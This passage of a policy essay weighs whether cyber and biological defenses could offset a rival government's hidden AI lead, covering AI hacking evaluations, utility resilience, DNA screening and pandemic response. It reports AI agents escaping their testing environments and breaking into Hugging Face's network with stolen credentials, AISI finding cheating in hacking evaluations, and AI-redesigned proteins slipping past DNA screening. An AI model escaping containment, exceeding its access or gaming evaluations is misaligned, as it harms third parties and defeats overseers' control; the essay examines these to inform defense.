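|---|---|---|---|
| 358 days | 39 | 45 | 57 |
| 38 days | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| 7 days | 1 | 7 | 19 |

With the slowest repairs, even a government with no lead would find about half of systems still open after a year and about a quarter after two. Inspectors who kept its lead to zero would shorten a 45-month window by only six months. With repairs as fast as those in the last row, most of the danger comes from the lead. Faster patching therefore makes everyone safer, but it can't make the window shorter than the covert lead. Only defenses that work without finding the flaw, such as a proof that it can't exist, could do that.

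The slow rows are closer to the present state of much open-source software. A rival with a model no better than Mythos Preview could probably rediscover many of the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic has reported and maintainers haven't patched. It could also find some of the thousands that nobody has checked. For this software, limits on hidden models would do little good until people checked and patched those flaws.

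Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and the Glasswing record suggests that they may benefit at different times. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software far safer, because developers will catch flaws before release. It also warns of a dangerous period before then, when people find flaws faster than they patch them. A freeze on permitted models would give maintainers time to catch up on patches, if somebody paid them for the work.

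## Power, water and other running systems: keeping service under attack

A software flaw does the most harm when it gives an attacker control of something people depend on, such as electricity or running water. Utilities can prevent that harm by keeping attackers out, or by keeping the service going after they get in. Keeping the service going may do more for an AI agreement, because a rival gains little from breaking into a thousand water companies if the water is back the same afternoon.

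### Why utilities plan for break-ins

*Industrial control systems* are the computers that run physical equipment. One might read a pressure gauge and open a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers call these systems *operational technology* (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that handles email and billing. An office replaces its laptops every few years, but a utility expects a pump controller to last about as long as the pump, often 20 years or more. By then the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business.

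Installing a patch usually means restarting the controller, which can stop the whole plant. If a plant installs patches only during a yearly maintenance shutdown, a patch released on a random day has an average deployment lag of about six months, even if nobody makes a mistake. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A company can do that with a website, but hardly with a chlorine pump that has to run all night.

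AI could watch control systems around the clock, but it might also cause outages. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action in these systems can be as disruptive as an attack. For example, an AI defender that mistakes a surge in demand for an intrusion and disconnects a substation could cause the same outage an attacker would.

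Ferguson was commenting on a British plan for AI agents to guard energy, water, healthcare and other services. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, wants the system running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, so it might not be ready until 2031. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

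Utilities therefore prepare for attackers who get in. They separate networks so that an intruder in the billing system can't reach the pumps. The strictest designs have no connection between the networks, or only a device that lets readings out and nothing in. Utilities also keep offline copies of each controller's settings so that engineers can rebuild it. They store spare parts for machines that an attacker might break and train crews to run equipment by hand.

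Separating networks limits how much an intruder can reach, though it doesn't make any one station harder to enter. Suppose a water company has 100 pumping stations, and an attacker has a 2% chance of getting into each. If all the stations share one network, the attacker needs only one of them to reach the rest, and the chance of getting into at least one is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, about 87%. The company should expect to lose 87 stations. If each station is on its own network, it should expect to lose two. If a better AI model raised the chance of entry to 20%, the attacker would almost certainly capture the whole shared network, but only about 20 of the separate stations. That is ten times as many separate stations as before, but separation still prevents most of the loss.

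### What AI models do in simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice attacks. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to carry it out.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview is better, because two equally good versions would differ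 by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance.

A second range, Cooling Tower, is closer to a utility. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with control systems. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

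Both ranges were easier to attack than a real, well-run network. They were small, they had no defenders or defensive tools, and the attacker started with access to the network. The model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

Alarms matter because an attacker that fails quietly can try again. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Now let defenders notice each failed attempt with probability $d$ and lock the attacker out for good when they do. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

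$$P = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)d}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, the attacker's chance is 46%. If a better model raises $s$ to 0.6, the chance rises to 75%, and it is still about 63% even if defenders notice 90% of failures. Good monitoring roughly halves the weaker attacker's chances but does much less against the stronger one, because the stronger one makes fewer mistakes for defenders to notice.

### How fast the attackers are improving

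AISI also tracks models' *time horizon* on shorter hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles, which were every eight months as of November 2025 and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

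If the length of hacking tasks that AI can automate doubles every 4.7 months, a government with a covert lead of six months could automate tasks about 2.4 times as long as the defenders' best model could, and a government with an 18-month lead could automate tasks about 14 times as long. With a doubling time of eight months, the factors are 1.7 and 4.8. These figures assume that the hidden project improves as fast as the leading public models, which may overstate the progress of a project that has to hide its chips.

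The doubling times are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks, relying on expert estimates for the rest. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, but the newest models do so well on the longest tasks that the test can barely measure them. AISI also limited how much computing each attempt could use, so the results understate what the models can do. In later posts, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models seem to improve, and that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

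The largest result since then came on December 1, 2026, on a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range had automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing, and the median took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, also solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

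The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is worrying for a government that relies on its defenses. OpenAI released the two models only a few months apart, and a covert lead of that size would have taken an attacker from never getting into this network to always getting in. Other tests show a smaller jump. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the top category.

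Zero Energy still had no people or AI watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop public versions of the models from helping with attacks, and one Windows security feature was off. A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Partly because of that mistake, the test doesn't show how well separating networks stops attackers. But specialists had worked on the network for months and still left a gap, and ordinary companies probably leave more.

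AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the NCSC was more cautious, saying the findings were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

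### Catching an AI intruder

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. No government was directing the agents, but the people defending the network had to do the same job as in a deliberate attack.

The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents stole credentials and used them to move between several groups of servers over a weekend.

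Hugging Face discovered the break-in when a language model that sorts its security alerts linked several signals together. Staff then closed the way in, removed the agents' access, and replaced the stolen credentials (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

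Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch, according to *SEC536*, a SANS course description. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell the agents' leftover test code from real malware. OpenAI, which was better placed to stop the agents early, had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

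Hugging Face investigated the attack with a weaker model than the attacker's. It first tried leading commercial models on the attack logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model that had scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Reading an intruder's logs seems to require much less skill than breaking in, so defenders with weaker models than the attacker's may still be able to clean up after an attack.

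But they may not be able to do it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took about a tenth as long as OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face. An intruder that fast in a power company's network could open the circuit breakers long before anyone noticed. A slower intruder could stay hidden until the day of a war, because it would leave far fewer traces than agents that act every 22 seconds.

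### Restoring service by hand

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut power to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been inside the networks of three regional electricity companies for months, apparently unnoticed, before they opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers from their control rooms.

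The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. An American government team that interviewed the companies' staff found that the companies were still operating with reduced automation two months later. In 2020, almost five years after the attack, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. Punishing the attackers with that degree of certainty would have meant waiting until then, long after the companies had restored power.

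The hackers' skill mattered a great deal for getting into the network, but very little once the crews had arrived. A better AI model might have got them in sooner, but it couldn't have stopped an engineer from closing a breaker by hand. Ukraine's companies still had crews who knew how to run the substations manually. A utility in a richer country that has let its field staff go because computers run the substations might take much longer to restore power.

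A more recent attack hit a government department whose services can't be restored by closing breakers. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack on a Thursday night and took many of its online services offline. Several were still down on Saturday, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers appeared to have used AI, but the government hasn't published technical findings.

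Regular payments continued as normal. There are about 2.5 million a day, according to LBC's *DWP cyber incident 'probably an attack', former UK technology chief says*. New claims were harder. The department brought in more than 1,000 extra staff to answer phones, and a minister asked people not to call except in an emergency, according to HeadTopics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack*, which summarizes a newspaper report. The department kept its most important service going and let the others slow down, which is roughly what Mazarr means by running in degraded mode.

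In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks, praised the shutdown but said such precautions reflect a limited ability to contain attacks. When nobody can tell how far an attacker has moved through a huge, connected network, he said, "the only safe option is to pull the plug". A utility with separate networks can shut down the one with the intruder and leave the others running.

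### Which measures would hold against a better model

| Measure | What a better model could do about it | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Find flaws that no patch covers yet | Poorly, until defenders' models catch up |
| Networks separated by software settings | Find a mistake in the settings | Partly |
| Networks with no connection between them | Very little without an insider or an infected laptop or update | Well |
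| Monitoring by people and AI | Act faster, make fewer mistakes and hide longer | Uncertain |
| Offline copies of settings and software | Corrupt the originals before anyone copies them | Well, if engineers keep older copies too |
| Manual operation | Shut down more sites at the same time | Well for a region, worse for a whole country |
| Spare equipment | Damage more machines | Well, until the spares run out |

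Like air filters and proven software, the measures that hold up best work even if no one recognizes the attack. They limit how long an outage lasts, so the attacker's covert lead mainly affects how many places lose service. That number can still be decisive, because each crew can be in only one place at a time.

Suppose a country has 15 repair crews and each needs two hours per substation. If 30 substations are down, the crews finish in two rounds, or four hours. If 3,000 are down, they need 200 rounds, or 400 hours, and the last towns wait almost 17 days. The attacker hits 100 times as many sites, but the total hours of lost service across all substations are about 6,700 times greater. Crews would start with hospitals and water pumps, so the harm would grow more slowly. But a national blackout would also stop the phones and fuel pumps that crews need, whereas in Ukraine most of the country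 still had power.

A hidden model could more easily reach 3,000 substations at once if they shared equipment and software. In Britain in November 2026, several meat suppliers said their refrigerators had warmed up overnight after hackers targeted software that supermarkets across Europe use. LBC and other news organizations reported the incident as one of a series of attacks. Separate networks don't help much against a flaw in a product that every site uses, or against a malicious update that each site installs for itself. Buying control equipment from several manufacturers would limit this kind of attack, but it would require more training and more kinds of spare parts.

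Manual operation also fails if the attacker breaks the machinery, as Stuxnet did to Iran's nuclear equipment. A crew can close an open breaker in minutes, but a large transformer can take a year or more to replace, and few utilities keep many spares. Simple mechanical protections help, such as a valve that opens at a fixed pressure whatever the computer commands. They work the same way against any AI model because they have no software to attack.

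Attackers have so far exploited weaknesses that don't require anything as strong as a hidden model. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC told reporters that recent AI-assisted attacks in Britain had exploited old weaknesses, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. Utilities can fix many of those weaknesses now, which would force a rival to use its best methods and risk revealing them.

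Manual fallback is also easier to test than most defenses against AI. A utility can switch off its control room for a day and time how long its crews take to restore service, whereas nobody can test a patched network against a model they have never seen. The exercise is just as informative if the next attacker has a far better model, provided it covers as many sites as the attack would.

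## Biology: whether detection, protection and medicine could keep pace

An epidemic can't be stopped at its source, as a blackout can be ended by closing breakers, because people infected there have already passed the disease on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". Dangerous pathogens spread by themselves, while defenders have to detect them and then organize vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people, so much of the damage usually happens before the response takes effect.

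Amodei thinks it "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance toward defense. Until it does, he would rely mainly on preventing attacks, for example with safeguards that keep AI models from helping to make weapons. Those safeguards would not stop a rival government from making weapons, because it controls its own hidden model and can leave them out.

### Racing an outbreak

Suppose each patient infects $R$ other people on average and each round of infection takes five days. If there are 100 new infections in the round when doctors identify the disease, then $t$ days later there are $100 \times R^{t/5}$ per round, until the disease starts to run out of people to infect.

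Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in 2020, and 326 days later regulators first authorized a vaccine that had passed a large trial. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut that wait to 100 days (see table).

| People each patient infects | New infections per round after 100 days | New infections per round after 326 days |
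|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nearly everyone has already had it | Nearly everyone has already had it |
| 1.5 | About 330,000 | Nearly everyone has already had it |
| 1.2 | About 3,800 | About 15 million |
| 1.1 | About 670 | About 50,000 |
| 0.75 | The outbreak is over | The outbreak is over |

The original Covid strain had an $R$ of roughly 3, so even a 100-day vaccine would come too late unless people changed their behavior. At an $R$ of 1.2, a 100-day vaccine would arrive in time to protect almost everyone, while one made at the 2020 pace would arrive after tens of millions of infections. So a vaccine's benefit depends heavily on whatever slows the spread before it arrives.

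A hidden AI model could help its owner design a worse virus. But vaccine makers can't start work until somebody notices the outbreak, whichever model helped design the virus, so a longer secret lead in AI doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait for the vaccine. A longer lead would mean a longer wait if the virus were unlike any that vaccine makers had studied.

### Screening DNA orders

The earliest defense is meant to keep dangerous genetic material away from attackers. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which check who the customer is and compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had voluntary standards for this screening since 2009, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a program to detect pathogens made with AI.

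Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips biosecurity checks may win the order. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a limited test for known sequences and their close variants. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI design software to rewrite hazardous proteins so that the sequences looked unfamiliar but, according to computer predictions, would still fold into similar shapes. The software produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and thousands passed through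 the screening undetected.

Horvitz describes in *The Paraphrase Project* how the researchers then worked with four DNA suppliers to repair the software. Donlon reports on the engineering site GlobalSpec that the repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous variants. These variants were only computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked as real proteins.

A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the repaired software could recognize the redesigned sequences from short pieces of them. It found that two of the four tools could do so reliably without further changes, and that newer versions of the other two did better than earlier ones. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design software may not be able to disguise a protein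 well enough to escape the repaired tools without spoiling its function.

But they expect better design software to eventually make this kind of screening ineffective. Developers would then need tools that predict what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, and none is ready for use. Screening therefore has the same weakness as software patching, since a government with a hidden model could have design tools a year ahead of those that suppliers' screening was built to handle.

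Rules on screening synthetic DNA are getting stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organization, describes a policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026 in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Laboratory machines that make DNA will have to block jobs that an approved screening program hasn't authorized.

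The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening too if they need it to sell in the United States.

Experts cautiously welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, so even advocates of screening expect some gaps.

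A government can make its own DNA, so screening wouldn't stop a covert state program. But if screening keeps amateurs from easily getting the material, a government that releases an engineered germ will find it harder to blame terrorists.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors often discover a new disease only when some patients become seriously ill, which may be weeks after the first infections. Testing sewage can reveal it sooner. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered extra vaccine doses to children there, although no one was known to have been paralyzed. They could do this because laboratories already had a test for polio and the vaccine was in stock, which may not be true for other viruses.

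Most sewage monitoring looks for a list of known viruses. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, and software searches the results for sequences that are unfamiliar or whose share keeps growing from week to week. It can therefore find a virus that nobody has described. But viruses that infect people make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, so a laboratory has to read a great deal of it to find a rare one, which costs money.

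A more sensitive system that detects an outbreak at a tenth of the size gives about ten days' more warning when $R$ is 3 and about two months' more when $R$ is 1.2, assuming five-day rounds as before.

Sampling travelers can also give early warning. Since 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a program that collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at American airports. In its first months the program found one Omicron subvariant 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. It has also tested wastewater from aircraft.

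AI may help interpret the samples. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If the claim holds up, clinics far from a major laboratory could use the model.

A warning doesn't protect anyone until officials act on it. An unfamiliar sequence may be harmless, and a government that closes schools over a false alarm will hesitate the next time. A rival that wanted to weaken the system could exploit that hesitation, so it helps to have responses that cause little disruption, such as turning up ventilation and handing out masks.

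### Masks and clean air

Respirators, like air filters, work against airborne germs that nobody has identified. But both have to be in place, or at least stockpiled, before the outbreak.

Air cleaning works by dilution. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate $G$ in a room of volume $V$, and clean air replaces the room's air $\lambda$ times an hour, the concentration of virus settles at about

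$$C = \frac{G}{\lambda V}$$

If $\lambda$ rises from one to six, the concentration falls to a sixth. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted respirator cuts the dose its wearer inhales to a tenth, so a nurse wearing one in the better-ventilated room would inhale a sixtieth of the original dose. At low doses, the risk of infection is roughly proportional to the dose.

Since 2023 the CDC has advised building owners to aim for at least five changes of clean air an hour. Engineers have also published a standard for reducing airborne infection, but both are mostly voluntary, and many older schools and offices fall well short. Amodei wants more research on *far-UVC*, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air and barely penetrates human skin. Far-UVC lamps could clean the air in a crowded room faster than most ventilation systems, but they also produce some ozone, and researchers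 are still studying the effects of long-term exposure.

Respirators are cheaper and governments could buy them sooner. In March 2020, American health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the respirators the country would need in a full-scale pandemic, and hospital staff spent months reusing masks meant for a single patient. Reusable rubber respirators last for years in storage. At an assumed price of $30 each, a country could equip 30 million essential workers for $900 million.

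That purchase would also help protect the other defenses. The crews who restart substations by hand and the engineers who patch hospital computers can't work if they are ill or afraid to come in. A rival might attack with a germ and a computer virus together, so a country needs to keep those workers healthy even if everyone else stays at home.

### How long medicine takes

Testing, manufacturing and review took up almost all the time needed to develop Moderna's Covid vaccine. Moderna and American government scientists settled on its design on January 13, 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, and the large trial began on July 27. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, 342 days after the genome became public.

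The scientists could work so quickly partly because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses. CEPI's plan for developing vaccines in 100 days would extend that head start to other viruses. It calls for prototype vaccines against the main virus families, trial sites and factories that are ready to start, and regulators who have agreed in advance what evidence they will accept. Defenders wouldn't need to know the exact virus in advance, but they would lose much of the head start if it were designed to fall outside the known families.

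People still have to wait for a vaccine after it is authorized. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. Even in a rich country, factories need months to make enough for everybody, and some people refuse vaccination.

Drugs can help in the meantime. In June 2020, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, reduced deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors had to run the trial to learn that it worked against Covid. Because the drug calms the body's damaging reaction to infection, it might also work against other infections that kill in the same way. The first highly effective antiviral pill for Covid reached American patients only at the end of 2021.

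### How much AI has helped attackers

Some of the best public evidence on AI's help to attackers comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks to teach themselves skills that scientists use to build viruses, working with a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

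Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. The pooled estimate for all the tasks is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

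The trial can't rule out that AI had a useful effect on the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people finished that the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The research groups SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

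Newer models probably make fewer of those mistakes. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also studied novices, whereas a government would hire virologists, who can spot bad advice and know which questions to ask.

Anthropic's own tests pointed to a larger effect. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 they suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic responded by releasing Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections. The trial's range allows for a doubling but makes a tripling look unlikely, at least for novices doing hands-on work.

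Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the models' safety tests, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A government with a covert AI project is a well-resourced actor, so the warning fits this case better than the novice trial does.

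Judgments about what AI can't do in biology have gone out of date quickly. *ADAPT* notes that in April 2025 the US National Academies reported that current tools couldn't design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. Five months later, scientists published the first working AI-generated genomes, for a virus that infects bacteria. The genomes were close enough to natural ones for existing screening to recognize them.

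But governments didn't need AI to build biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in the 1970s and secretly ran a huge weapons program anyway. A hidden model would therefore add to an existing danger, and how much it would help a government is harder to measure than how much it would help a novice.

### AI on the defenders' side

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026, and a month later began offering it to organizations working on defense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company will sponsor access for trusted developers who build tools for screening, early detection and pandemic planning. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first partners, is working on screening that judges a DNA sequence by its function. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and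 evaluate possible treatments, and CEPI will have access for its vaccine work, including work on an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time.

OpenAI has announced who gets the model but has not yet reported any results from the partners. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a wider plan, which aims to make AI strengthen preparedness faster than it increases risk.

How much AI speeds up a vaccine depends on which step it shortens. If a model had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, it would have saved two of the 342 days. AI could save more time against a poorly understood virus, where scientists might otherwise spend months finding out which part a vaccine should target. AI might also help plan trials, spot manufacturing problems and prepare documents for regulators, but volunteers' immune systems still need weeks to respond to a dose, and a trial has to wait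 for enough people to catch the disease.

AI may help more before an outbreak than during one. Developers can use a model now to prepare prototype vaccines for many virus families and to improve the software that searches sewage data. This work would still be useful if a rival's model were a year ahead, because a factory that can make a new vaccine in weeks is valuable whoever designed the virus.

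### How far defenses could cancel a lead

An outbreak dies out if defenders prevent a share of infections greater than

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

For an outbreak to die out, the share of infections prevented must exceed 67% when each patient would infect three others, 83% when each would infect six, and about 93% at 15, a typical estimate for measles in a population with no immunity. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and nobody has shown that a designed virus could spread much faster. So if clean air and respirators could prevent 95% of airborne infections, an outbreak of a virus designed with a hidden model would die out even if the virus were much more contagious than Covid.

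No country is close to 95%. Filters in schools and offices don't protect families at home, where many infections happen, and few people will wear a respirator for months. In the spring of 2020, much of Western Europe brought $R$ from about 3 to below 1 without a vaccine, mostly by keeping people apart. This worked against a newly discovered virus, but it closed large parts of the economy. Cleaner air, better masks and earlier warning would let a government use shorter and less drastic restrictions, but a rival might consider even those a victory if its own economy kept running.

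If a country released a virus and it spread back home, the country's economy might not withstand it. Vaccinating the whole population in advance against a disease nobody else had heard of would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence. Vaccinating a few thousand soldiers and officials would be much easier to hide, so the risk of the virus coming back is a weaker deterrent for a government that cares little about the rest of its population.

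The threat of punishment adds some restraint, but it depends on identifying the attacker. According to Homeland Security Newswire, a project of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and the Atlantic Council concludes that the United States still isn't fully ready to determine who was responsible for a biological attack, and that AI might design biological agents that existing methods can't trace.

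A lead in biology could therefore become less harmful, perhaps much less, but present defenses can't make it harmless. The strongest protection would come from air cleaning and respirators, which governments have mostly not yet bought or installed. These wouldn't help against germs that spread through food or insects, or against diseases of crops and livestock. Defenders would have to rely on early detection and medicine for those threats, and even a few months' lead could matter a great deal.

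## Whether rivals can share defenses without sharing weapons

Submarines steadied the nuclear standoff because both sides had them. If the Soviet Union had been unable to strike back, it would have had more reason to fear a surprise attack, and to fire first in a crisis. AI defenses could cause the same problem if only one side has them. A government might be happy to sign an agreement once its pumps and hospitals were safe, but its rival has to sign too, and those defenses may make the rival feel less secure.

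### Why the superpowers limited missile defenses

Suppose a country builds a missile shield that can stop 200 warheads. If its rival launches 1,550 at once, 1,350 get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the country strikes first and destroys 95% of the rival's warheads, only about 78 are left to retaliate, and the shield stops them all. So the shield helps the country far more if it strikes first. A rival that saw the shield being built would probably build more missiles, and in a crisis it might launch them early rather than risk losing them.

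At a 1967 summit in New Jersey, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defenses. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied indignantly that defenses protect people and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons instead. In 1972 his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defenses and let each side protect two small areas with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut that to one area. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller hostile states.

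President Reagan wanted to replace the threat of retaliation with defenses against missiles. When he proposed the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983, he conceded that combining defenses with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression. His solution was to share the defenses. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the United States would hand over the technology once it worked, so that both countries could safely give up their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev didn't believe him, pointing out that the United States wouldn't even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines. He wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

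Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt beyond the milking machines. Reagan was promising something that a later president would have to deliver, after the United States had a working shield and the Soviet Union had given up its missiles. The blueprints would also have shown Soviet engineers how to get past the shield, giving that president a strong reason to break the promise. An offer to share AI defenses would be easier to believe if the sharing started now, while neither side has much to lose.

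### Which AI defenses would worry a rival

Patching a power grid doesn't weaken nuclear retaliation, because a patched grid can't stop missiles. But a government that could black out its rival's cities may hold back partly because it fears a blackout at home, and good defenses would remove that fear. Suppose an attacker gains 50 units by attacking an unprotected grid and loses 80 if its own unprotected grid is hit in reprisal, and good defenses cut either figure to a tenth. The attacker then loses 30 on balance if neither side has defenses, gains 42 if only it has them, and loses 3 if both do.

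| Which country has defenses | Gain from attacking | Cost of the reprisal | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 80 | −30 |
| Only the attacker | 50 | 8 | +42 |
| Only the victim | 5 | 80 | −75 |
| Both | 5 | 8 | −3 |

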